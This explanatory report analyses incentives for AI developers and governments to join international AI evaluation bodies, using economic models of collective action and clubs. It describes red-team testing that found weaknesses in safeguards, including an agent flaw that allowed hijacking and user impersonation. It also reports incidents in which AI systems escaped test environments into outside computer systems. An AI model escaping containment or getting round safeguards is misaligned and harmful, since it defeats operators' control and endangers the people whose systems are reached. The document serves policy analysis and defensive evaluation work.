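# Incentives for AI Developers and States to Join International AI Evaluation Bodies

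## What is an international AI evaluation body, and what does joining one involve?

An international AI evaluation body is a standing arrangement among several states, with or without private firms, that tests advanced AI models or sets shared methods for testing them. The main one in operation is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), whose members are nine countries and the European Union. The Network gives advice and cannot block a model's release, so what it can achieve depends on which governments and frontier developers choose to take part. Governments take part by sending their testing institutes. Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of general capability.

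### What evaluators test, and why they want access before release

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards against misuse work. The simplest kind resembles a multiple-choice exam that a computer marks. The Network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for independent testers, lists several harder kinds. In red-team testing, testers attack a model's safeguards to find weak points. Agentic evaluations give the model software tools and a long task to complete. Propensity evaluations measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Human uplift studies measure how much better people do a job with the model than with an alternative such as an internet search.

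A model can score low on a test of an ability it has, because some abilities don't appear under default settings. Testers therefore rewrite their instructions to the model, change the settings and try again, a process they call capability elicitation. Testers who do this poorly can greatly overestimate or underestimate a model's abilities. The work takes skilled people and a good deal of time working directly with the model.

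Pre-release access is permission for outsiders to test a model before the public can use it, sometimes with its safeguards reduced. The timing matters because a government that first sees a model on launch day learns of a dangerous ability no sooner than the people who might abuse it. Reducing the safeguards matters because, when the public version of a model refuses a question about pathogens, testers learn that the safeguard worked that time but little about what someone who got around it could obtain.

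Public information is a poor substitute. Many published scores come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and the Network's guide warns that a model may score higher if its training data included the questions. Keeping the questions or answers private reduces that risk, but then someone has to arrange to run the private test on the model. Other benchmarks have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between leading models. Evaluators also withhold some of the details that a security ministry would most want. A paper by Canada's institute, summarised in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), argues for maximum transparency but accepts that evaluators should withhold sensitive material on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and what they learn about defeating safeguards.

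Governments can study some questions without early access to a model. For example, AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to a brief from the UN's scientific panel on AI described in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). A government can study that problem by buying ordinary access once a model is on sale. The case for joining an international body is strongest where the risk is severe and the useful evidence is private.

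### The Network

Governments set up the Network in November 2024 under the name International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The British testing institute is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce.

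In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members removed "safety" from the Network's name and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The US had already dropped the word from its institute's name, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026).

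UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out what the members had agreed on by February 2026. They agreed that an evaluation should have a stated purpose, methods that others can repeat, and headline findings that a non-specialist can follow. Testers should also check how models perform in different languages and cultures. The members had not settled what evaluators should share. Openness about methods lets others check a result, but it may also help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

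The Network met again in July 2026, in Seoul, with industry and civil society groups present. The meeting coincided with the completion of its first best-practice document, the guide to automated evaluation, twenty months after the Network was founded. The guide covers only the most routine part of the field, existing tests that a computer can mark. It leaves out red-teaming, agentic evaluations, propensity tests and uplift studies, and it gives no advice on interpreting results. These are large omissions, since they include many of the tests a government would use to find out whether a model is dangerous. The members plan further guidance, particularly on agents.

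The Network's stated tasks give it no authority over developers. The UK government describes it as a group that exchanges knowledge and aligns on best practice, and the 2026 guide is for third-party evaluators, who don't have to follow it. The campaign group ControlAI wants governments to turn their national institutes into regulators that can enforce safety standards, which implies that most of them lack that power now. Any legal power a member has over developers comes from its own law, as the EU's does from its AI Act.

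Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, counts the Network among the most tangible results of the international AI summits. Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, wants closer ties between the institutes and the UN's scientific panel, so that a wider group of countries helps decide what to measure.

### A scale of authority

Existing and proposed bodies differ mainly in how much authority their members give them. From least to most:

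1. Shared methods. Members agree on how to test, and each then tests on its own. The Network's 2026 guide is an example.
2. Joint tests. Institutes from several countries test the same models together and compare results, as Network members have done in their joint testing exercises.
3. A consortium that includes firms. Companies take part as members and help to write the methods. The NIST AI Consortium, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), works this way, although it is a national body.
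4. Certification. A body checks its members against a standard and issues a pass on which others can rely. Under one proposed scheme, an international organisation would certify a country's whole system of rules for civilian AI, instead of certifying single firms or models.
5. An agency that sets standards and verifies them. The leaders of Finland and Norway proposed exploring such an institution in September 2026.

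The third step has no clear international example. The NIST consortium has brought together more than 280 organisations, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and admits those that can contribute expertise, products, data or models. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found no public record of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, has no state members. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which use it to share information about threats from frontier AI.

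Certification changes the nature of membership most. In a body that only shares methods or runs joint tests, the developer decides what to do about a bad result. Once other countries rely on a certificate, a developer or state that fails to get one can lose benefits such as access to a market.

The most ambitious proposal is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. It asks UN member states to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The call itself founds no agency, defines no thresholds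 and sets up no mandatory testing, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out, so governments would still have to negotiate all three.

### What members hand over and what they receive

A small American programme shows what developers give and receive in an evaluation. In July 2026 NIST opened a testing service in which developers submit models and NIST runs them on data that the developers never see. Keeping the data out of training runs keeps the scores meaningful. In return, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, each developer learns how its model performs in several fields and how it compares with other models on the same measures. The first tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, measure performance, so developers have little to fear from the results.

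An international body that tests for dangerous abilities asks for more. No existing body yet offers every part of the bargain, which looks roughly like this.

| Member | Hands over | Receives |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Early access to models, engineers' time, technical information, some freedom over when and how to release | Findings about its own models, outside expertise, recognition of one test in several countries, a voice in how testing works |
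| Government with frontier developers | Consent to foreign testing of its firms' models, specialist staff, money, information about threats | Other members' findings and methods, early warning, influence over common standards |
| Government without them | Specialist staff, money, incident reports, some freedom to choose its own test methods | Findings about models from abroad, early warning, testing methods, a voice |

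Staff may be the hardest of these to spare. France's institute has published advice on what evaluators should do first when time, computing power, access and expertise are all short, and UK AISI lists this advice among the Network's recent work. National institutes also bring assets that are hard to buy. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) lists in-house technical expertise, a mandate to work with other countries, and the standing to bring a country's AI organisations together. The paper compares three possible groups for setting standards: the countries that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI, those countries plus China, and a group open to all countries. A wider group would represent more countries, but each member would have to trust more governments with what it shares.

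Much of what governments gain from joining is information that they could not gather alone. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has listed comparable assessments, common terms, lessons from serious incidents and a stronger capacity to test AI in local conditions as benefits. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026) quotes him arguing in July 2026 that if countries align their testing methods, "safety travels with the technology". Countries that are seldom heard also value having a voice. Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, also in July, had never before taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica.

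### Limited influence

The bargain depends on members having limited influence. They can test, comment and help set methods, but they cannot block a release or give orders to a firm or a state.

A developer that shares its models before launch accepts some outside pressure on its decisions. If testers find a serious weakness a week before launch, they cannot order a delay, but the company must choose whether to fix the problem, wait, or release the model knowing that a government has a record of the warning. The developer can no longer remain unaware of the weaknesses testers find, and it loses some control over who else learns of them.

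For a government, joining means spending money and scarce staff on tests whose results a developer may disregard. A host state, where frontier developers are based, can also restrict what those developers share with foreigners. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, the Trump administration blocked American companies in 2026 from giving Britain's AISI early access to their models for safety testing, then lifted the block on 11 October. Both countries were members of the Network throughout, which suggests that membership alone guarantees little.

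### Who wants a stronger body

Pressure for more authority grew in the autumn of 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems got out of their test environments and into outside computer systems. The Finnish and Norwegian call began on 21 September with 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. The Hindustan Times noted that the leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 32 states and the European Commission had signed by 20 November.

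On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for a narrower international body, which would set standards for containing AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and keep a registry of significant security incidents. They said the registry should eventually become public. According to CNA, they also said that developers should at first keep frontier models physically cut off from outside networks, and that voluntary commitments by industry are not enough. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on AI. LeCun did not sign, and has argued that the recent incidents mostly reflect poor engineering. Days before the letter, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Act is sufficient to deal with the risks from rogue AI systems.

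On 23 November 2026, at the close of a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres made his own call for UN member states to begin discussing a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. According to allAfrica, its elements include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support for countries that need help to apply them. He wanted states to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

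It is unclear how much authority this would involve. According to Global Issues, Guterres's envoy for digital technologies, Amandeep Singh Gill, had told reporters three days earlier that the framework is "not a treaty, it's not regulation", and that countries could use it to build their own safety infrastructure. By that description, the framework belongs near the bottom of the scale, close to shared methods. But Guterres also wants independent oversight behind it, which would require a body with considerably more power than the Network has, and its members would have to agree to grant that power.

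## When is joining worth more than staying out?

If an international body finds that a new model would help someone make a biological weapon, and the developer fixes the problem before release, people everywhere are safer, including those whose governments never joined. Economists call such a benefit a public good because, once one person has it, nobody can practically keep it from others. A government that considers only its own interests will want the body to exist but other governments to pay for it. Safer AI alone therefore gives each government or developer little reason to join.

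### Public goods and members-only benefits

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people who share an interest often fail to act on it, even when they all agree on what it is. Patriotism is a strong motive, yet no major modern state has funded itself through voluntary contributions, so states collect taxes. A member who receives a tenth of the benefit from a project will pay for it alone only if the total benefit is at least ten times the cost. As a group grows, each member's share shrinks and the cost of organising everyone rises.

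Olson's remedy was the selective incentive, a reward or penalty that depends on whether the individual has contributed. Members-only benefits, such as confidential findings about foreign models or having one test recognized in several countries, would be rewards of this kind. A published safety report would not qualify, because outsiders can read it. The incentive also has to be worth more to a member than the member's share of the costs.

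Elinor Ostrom's *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* notes that Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis", but Olson made an exception for small groups. If one member would benefit enough to justify paying the full cost of a shared good, it will probably do so. If no member would benefit that much, but there are few enough for each to notice what the others do, the group may or may not provide the good. Frontier AI is closer to these small groups than to a nation of taxpayers, since a few companies and host states matter most. Olson expected the largest member of a small group to bear more than its share of the cost, and suggested that this could help explain why large countries carry disproportionate burdens in the United Nations and NATO.

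An evaluation body that only tests models can start with a few developers, but one that can delay releases needs almost all of them. Agreeing on test methods is like lobbying for a tax cut, where every supporter helps and a firm that stays out takes nothing from the rest. Delaying a release after a bad test result is more like restricting output to raise prices, where a single outsider can expand and take the other firms' customers. A developer outside the agreement can sell to the customers who are waiting, so nearly every developer has to take part, which gives each holdout great bargaining power.

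James Buchanan, another economist, published a theory of clubs in the same year as Olson's book. It deals with goods that a group can share while excluding others. Essential Scholars' *Essential James Buchanan* (2023) explains it with a swimming pool. With more members, each pays a smaller share of the bill, but the group needs a bigger pool, which costs more. The theory determines the best number of members and pool size together.

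In an evaluation body, the crowding would come mainly from the need to keep some findings secret. Each additional government that learns how to defeat a model's safeguards could leak that information. Any number of countries can use the same test methods without this problem. The best size is therefore much larger for a group that shares test methods than for one that shares dangerous findings. A small group could still be useful, because a few states host most of the developers that matter.

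### A simple model of joining

A small model shows how these benefits add up. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let *m* be the share of the world's frontier AI capability that the body can test, which we can call its coverage. The yearly value of membership is

V(m) = v0 + v1·m

Here v0 stands for benefits that don't depend on coverage, such as training for a government's own testers. The second term stands for benefits that grow with coverage, such as findings about foreign models. Membership costs C a year in staff, money, disclosure and lost freedom of action. Both V and C are relative to the outside option, which is whatever the government or developer would have if it stayed out. The general benefit of safer AI doesn't appear, because an outsider receives it too. (A very large member is an exception, since its own decision to join may noticeably improve safety.)

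Joining pays when V(m) is at least C, which means when coverage reaches (C − v0)/v1. The threshold moves as follows.

| Case | v0 | v1 | C | Coverage at which joining pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2 | 10 | 6 | 0.4 |
| Cheaper membership | 2 | 10 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Larger fixed benefits | 6 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Stricter terms, same findings | 2 | 10 | 8 | 0.6 |
| Stricter terms, better findings | 2 | 16 | 8 | 0.375 |

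In the starting case, an empty body and a full one are both stable. When coverage is close to zero, membership is worth 2 and costs 6, so nobody joins. At full coverage it is worth 12, so nobody leaves. The founders need to get coverage past 40%. They could cut the cost of membership or offer enough fixed benefits to make joining early worthwhile whether or not others join. They could also write an agreement that takes effect only when its signatories reach 40% coverage, so that no one has to bear the cost of membership while it exceeds the benefits.

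The last two rows concern the trade-off between demanding terms and wide membership. Stricter terms make membership more burdensome and normally drive members away. But if the extra demands also produce better findings for members, the threshold can fall. Requiring deeper access for testers could have this effect, but requiring more paperwork would not.

A single absent state can keep everyone else out. If a host state has 75% of frontier capability and stays outside, coverage cannot exceed 0.25. The others then gain at most 2 + 10 × 0.25 = 4.5 from joining, less than the cost of 6, so they stay out too.

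The host may also have little to gain. If it already knows what its own firms' models can do, it would learn only about the remaining 25% by joining, and with the same numbers its benefit is also only 4.5. The others could make up the host's 1.5 shortfall, since each would gain 6 after costs if the host joined. But the host, like Olson's holdout, has the bargaining power to ask for much more than 1.5.

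### When outsiders get the benefits too

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) studies agreements whose benefits nobody can withhold from outsiders. No court can force a state to sign a treaty, so the treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and the members are willing to carry out any punishment they threaten.

In one of his examples, each of five identical states can give up 4 units to provide 3 units to every state, itself included. If two of them sign a treaty and act, each receives 6 and gives up 4, for a net gain of 2, while the three outsiders gain 6 each. A third signatory would gain only 5, compared with 6 as an outsider, so no third state signs. The original two stay because, if one left, the other would stop acting and both would get nothing. The treaty therefore stays at two members, although each of the five states would gain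 11 if they all took part.

Membership stops growing as soon as there are enough signatories to make acting together worthwhile. When the action is very valuable compared with its cost, a few signatories are enough, and every other state can free-ride. This leads to Barrett's result that treaties attract the widest membership where there is least to gain. With 150 states, if acting costs a state 149 and gives every state 1, all 150 will cooperate, and each will be better off by 1. If acting costs a state 4 and gives every state 3, full cooperation would leave each state 446 better off, but only two would sign.

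Barrett assumes that states are identical, can see what the others do, and care about the future almost as much as the present, and that outsiders enjoy the full benefit of an agreement. He notes that some agreements, including those on trade, don't fit the model. An evaluation body that keeps valuable findings for its members doesn't fit it either. In Barrett's model, each new member beyond the minimum would do better outside. The participation model differs because each new member makes joining more attractive to the next.

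Publishing everything would spread the benefits as widely as possible, but it would also weaken the reason to join, because outsiders would benefit too, as in Barrett's case. Members could instead publish their methods and keep some findings to themselves.

Barrett also looks at the minimum number of members that many treaties require before they take effect. Most treaties end up with more members than the minimum, so he thinks the rule usually helps states coordinate and does little to deter free-riding. The 40% rule would play the same coordinating role in the participation model.

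### Penalties for staying out

Penalties for staying out can also make joining worthwhile. William Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, modelled a group of countries that agree to cut carbon emissions and put a tariff on imports from countries that don't join. Without a penalty, the only stable groups cut emissions very little, but small trade penalties made a large group stable. In the participation model, a penalty of 4 on outsiders removes the threshold and has the same effect as raising v0 from 2 to 6.

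*Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Lashkaripour, 2025) tested the idea in a model with many countries and industries. Border taxes on carbon, added to existing tariffs, achieved only 3.4% of what the best worldwide carbon price would achieve. Nordhaus's club achieved 33–68%, because its members threatened tariffs that a country could avoid by joining. These results come from simulations, and the range is wide.

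Rewards and penalties can have the same effect on a country's decision, but *Rewards and Punishments* (2014) points out that they place very different demands on whoever supplies them. Rewards take more resources as more members qualify, while penalties take few if everyone joins and the most when many refuse.

A club with penalties must also decide how much to demand of its members. IIASA's *William Nordhaus a new model for climate treaties* (2014) reports that participation in Nordhaus's model varied with the carbon price. Niskanen Center's *Potential challenges to a climate club* adds that countries would struggle to agree on a price, partly because the price depends on how much they value preventing future harm. Governments that disagree about the risks from AI would have the same difficulty deciding how much testing to require.

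Nordhaus's result depends on members trading enough with outsiders to hurt them, and being willing to bear their share of the damage. An AI club without the main host states would be in a weak position, because if it shut out the leading developers' models, its own companies and citizens would lose access to them. The threat to shut out models would be far stronger from a club that included a large market and a major host state.

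### Joining is different from being honest

A developer can join and submit a model for testing without disclosing a stronger version it uses internally, and a government can join but withhold what it knows about a serious incident. The participation model shows when they would join, but a separate condition is needed to show when they would be honest.

Suppose that concealment brings a one-time gain of *g*. With probability *q*, the other members detect it and expel the offender, who then loses the net benefit of membership, V − C, every year from the next year on. Let *d* be the weight the member puts on next year compared with this one. A benefit two years away has weight d², three years away d³, and so on, and these weights add up to d/(1 − d). Honesty pays when

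g ≤ q · (d/(1 − d)) · (V − C)

With q = 0.5, d = 0.8 and V − C = 3, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 4 × 3 = 6. The member will disclose honestly unless it can gain more than 6 by hiding something. If the chance of detection and expulsion falls to 0.1, the limit drops to 1.2. If the chance stays at 0.5 but d falls to 0.5, so that next year counts for half as much as this one, the limit is 0.5 × 1 × 3 = 1.5. A company that fears losing the race this year, or a government that expects to lose the next election, may discount the future that heavily.

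The condition also implies that coverage must be wider to keep members honest than to make joining worthwhile. In the starting case, membership has a net value of 3 when coverage is 0.7. At 0.4, the point where joining becomes worthwhile, the net value is zero, so a member loses nothing if expelled and even a small temptation is enough to make it act dishonestly.

The benefits of membership have to continue, because expulsion deters a member only if the member would lose something. A developer that receives a permanent certificate in its first year loses nothing if it is expelled in its second, and it even saves money if membership has a yearly cost. If the certificate needs renewal, or members receive new findings each year, an expelled developer would lose those future benefits.

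The threat of expulsion also has to be believable. Suppose coverage is 0.7 and one member supplies 0.4 of it. If the others expel that member, coverage falls to 0.3 and membership is worth 5 to each of them, less than its cost of 6. They would do better to forgive the offence, and the offender knows this. Barrett argues that, in treaties generally, a punishment deters nobody if the punishers would rather renegotiate than impose it. For a very large member, *q* could be close to zero even if testers detect every deception.

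In Barrett's model, a treaty that stops states from staying out needs nothing more to enforce compliance. The worst the other states can do to one that cheats is treat it as if it had left, and that threat is already enough to keep it in. But Barrett assumes that everyone can see who is cooperating. An evaluation body exists largely because outsiders can't see what a developer has, so it can't rely on this result.

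### Shallow agreements are easy to obey

In the early 1990s, scholars including Abram and Antonia Chayes found that states generally keep to their treaties with little enforcement. They blamed most breaches on vague wording, limited capacity or events outside a government's control, and recommended help and transparency over punishment. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accepted most of these findings but rejected the conclusion drawn from them. States choose which treaties to sign and tend to choose ones they can easily keep, so compliance may be high without enforcement because the treaties demand little.

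Downs and colleagues therefore measured the depth of a treaty by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model of a trade agreement, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. The threat of returning to those tariffs for two periods can support a cut of 5%. Deeper cuts give each country more temptation to cheat and need longer punishments, and even a permanent return to high tariffs cannot support a cut of more than about 37%. In the honesty condition, a deeper agreement means a larger *g*.

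Their evidence from real treaties supports the same conclusion, although it is less precise. SALT II, an American–Soviet arms agreement, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. When world trade rules became more demanding in the 1990s, governments also made retaliation against violators almost automatic. But Downs and colleagues acknowledged that some deep arms agreements had no enforcement provisions, and were unsure how to count them because the Soviet Union was collapsing.

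The argument assumes that each state would gain by breaking the rules while the others keep them. Downs and colleagues conceded that it "fizzles" if most agreements only help states to coordinate, like a rule about which side of the road to drive on. An evaluation body would involve both coordination and incentives to break the rules. Once members have chosen a common way to report results, none gains much by using another, but a developer may gain a great deal by hiding a dangerous ability shortly before a launch. The Network's success in agreeing on methods is therefore weak evidence that its members would disclose dangerous abilities.

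### Where the model falls short

Nobody knows what membership will be worth until the body has worked for some time. Suppose membership costs 6 a year and will turn out to be worth either 2 or 12 a year, with equal odds. The average value is 7, so a government that joins at once and cannot leave gains an average of 1 a year. A government that waits a year to learn the value, and joins only if it is 12, gains an average of 3 a year from then on.

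A right to leave removes most of the risk of joining early. An early member can expect the first year's average gain and can still leave if the bargain turns out to be bad. The right is less useful to a developer, which can leave the body but can't take back what testers have learned about its models. Waiting to see whether membership is worthwhile works only if someone else joins first.

The model has one kind of member, but a real body has to attract developers and states at once. A government values membership for the developers it can reach, and a developer values it for the governments that will accept its test results, so each may wait for the other to join first. Even when both are willing, a host state can stop the exchange, as the United States did for part of 2026.

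Barrett points out that firms can sign contracts that courts will enforce, while states must rely on self-enforcing agreements. A developer's promise of access could therefore be firmer than its government's, if the government lets the developer keep it.

The model treats a state as a single decision-maker, but the burdens of joining may fall on a few companies and a security ministry, while the benefits spread across the public. The companies then have more reason to lobby than the public does. Domestic politics can also keep a state from punishing violations. Downs and colleagues cite a history of the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships between the world wars. According to that history, the United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged a response to many of those that officials knew about or suspected.

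The most serious problem is rivalry. So far we have assumed that each member cares only about its own gain, but a state that fears a rival may count part of the rival's gain as its own loss. If joining brings it 3 and brings the rival 5, and it subtracts 60% of the rival's gain, its net gain is zero. The two states could then refuse an agreement that would make both safer.

How much a state risks by joining the same body as a rival depends on what the two share. A method for keeping criminals from using AI to make a pathogen protects both countries and does little to change the balance of power between them. Details of how a leading model gained its abilities could help the rival catch up, so a state that wants to keep its lead would have reason to withhold them even if it joined.

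## What does a developer gain by letting an outside body test its models?

Frontier developers already give government testers access to unreleased models, mostly under agreements with the American and British institutes. A developer can rely on those agreements instead of joining an international body, so the international body has to offer something more.

### The record of government testing

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American testing agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST, the institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies and to work closely with its British counterpart. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI later renegotiated the agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed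 agreements in May 2026.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements that let CAISI test developers' models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from across the government may take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. NIST didn't say how many found a problem or led a developer to change anything.

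By October 2026 the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The agreements remain voluntary, so each of these companies must expect to gain something from them.

### Expertise that companies can't easily hire

Testing by a government body can give a developer expertise that its own biologists and security researchers lack, because much of what governments know about weapons and foreign attackers is secret. Microsoft gave expertise as a main reason for its agreements with CAISI and AISI when it announced them in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. Microsoft regularly tests its own models, but it considers work with governments necessary for risks to national security and large-scale public safety, because the expertise is "uniquely held" by such institutes and the agencies around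 them. It also expects testing to build public trust and hopes to improve the methods.

Microsoft's two agreements cover different work. With CAISI, it is developing ways to probe models for unexpected behaviour and potential misuse. With AISI, it is studying dangerous abilities, the safeguards against them, and how chatbots treat people in sensitive situations. A company that already works with one institute can therefore still gain from working with a second.

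An outside body's expertise can help a developer build safeguards. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons, to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations, to detect attempts to misuse its Claude models for nuclear purposes. According to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, the company already runs the classifier on Claude's traffic, and early data suggest that it works well, though this is Anthropic's assessment of its own safeguard.

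Anthropic also planned to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar classifiers with the NNSA. Rivals have little reason to join a testing scheme for a safeguard they can copy. They have more reason to join to get their own models tested, because most of the findings from such a test are useful only to the model's developer.

A large international body would probably be worse than a national institute at giving developers the benefit of classified knowledge. Governments share such knowledge with few foreigners, and a tester from a country without nuclear weapons may have little of it to share.

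### Flaws that government testers found

In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their work with the two institutes. The accounts are unusually detailed about what the testers received and what the companies changed.

The longest project described in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) concerned safeguards against biological misuse. From May 2025, UK AISI tested the safeguards in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users, and in GPT-5. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased versions of the safeguards, models without some of their usual restrictions, its internal rules on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also turned off some protections so that AISI could test the others separately.

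The teams met about once a week through both launches that summer. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI corrected product settings, changed how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its classifiers. AISI judged that the full set of safeguards had become substantially stronger.

OpenAI had also put more than 5,000 hours into other tests of its biological safeguards, so AISI's reports added to a large existing effort. But the number of reports may overstate the danger to the public. AISI had inside information and OpenAI had stopped its system from banning the testers' accounts, so some of the weaknesses would have been much harder for a real attacker to find.

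CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent concerned ordinary computer security. Early access helped its team understand the agent's design, and it later tested the released product. It found two flaws that could, in some circumstances, have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems available to the agent and impersonate the user on websites. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but it then developed an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report.

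Anthropic gave both institutes access to several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the system it uses to detect attempts to get around a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), testers received models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, along with design documents, lists of known weaknesses and the classifiers' live scores. They found a range of weaknesses, one of which led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards to address the whole class of problem rather than block only the one attack.

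Testers found some of these flaws before release and others afterwards. Both companies concluded that testers find more through a continuing relationship than in a single test. Such a relationship should also make concealment less tempting, by the honesty condition described earlier. Timing still matters. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI in 2026, AISI missed the period before launch when the company could still change the safeguards.

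The companies chose what to disclose, and neither had much reason to publicise a test that found nothing or a warning that it ignored. The institutes support the companies' accounts. NIST says CAISI's work led to concrete security improvements, and the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards. But the institutes depend on the companies for access and also benefit when the testing looks successful. There is good evidence that government testers can find serious flaws, but much weaker evidence about how often they do.

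### A say in how testing works

A developer that helps design a test can point out where the test would give misleading results, and it learns early what it will have to prove. It may also steer the test towards things it already does well.

Companies already have this influence at the national level. Microsoft's agreement with CAISI includes joint work on test data and procedures. In October 2026 Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, published the first benchmark from its own partnership with CAISI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the benchmark has 600 questions about chemistry that could serve either harmless or harmful purposes. Scale built the test for the government, then ran it on about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use.

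The same month, NIST and two American security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents break their operators' rules during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that a task group of the NIST consortium commented on them. Any developer can follow the finished practices, but members of the group had a chance to shape them, so influence over methods is closer to a members-only benefit than access to them is.

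Too much of this influence would make a good test result less valuable to the developer, because customers who learn that it designed its own test have reason to discount the result.

### The case for audits

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the fullest argument that developers should want outside scrutiny for commercial reasons. They define an audit as a rigorous check of a developer's safety and security claims and practices by outside experts who can see confidential information. The audit should cover the whole company, because a developer's main product may be well protected while a more dangerous model runs inside the company or thieves could steal a model and use it without safeguards.

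The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much they can rely on an audit.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Ordinary software access to several versions of a model, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in safeguards | $300,000–600,000 |
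| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Deeper access to models, internal records, interviews with staff | Negligence, selective reporting of good results | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years. Full access to models, training data and records of computer use | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Checks on hardware, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception by a determined company | Several million dollars a year |

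Brundage and colleagues say the costs are very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

An AAL-1 auditor accepts most of what the company says without verifying it and cannot detect deliberate concealment. An AAL-2 auditor gathers more direct evidence but still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. The 2025 government tests don't fit neatly into either level, because the testers had deep access to a few safeguards but examined little of the rest of the company.

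The paper gives several reasons why developers would seek audits. An audit can find a problem before it causes a costly incident. Business customers and government agencies can rely on the audit instead of each testing the model themselves. If the developer ends up in court, the audit may help show that the developer took reasonable care. Insurers need better information about AI risks, and some refuse to cover them. Audits could supply that information and lower the cost of insurance and capital.

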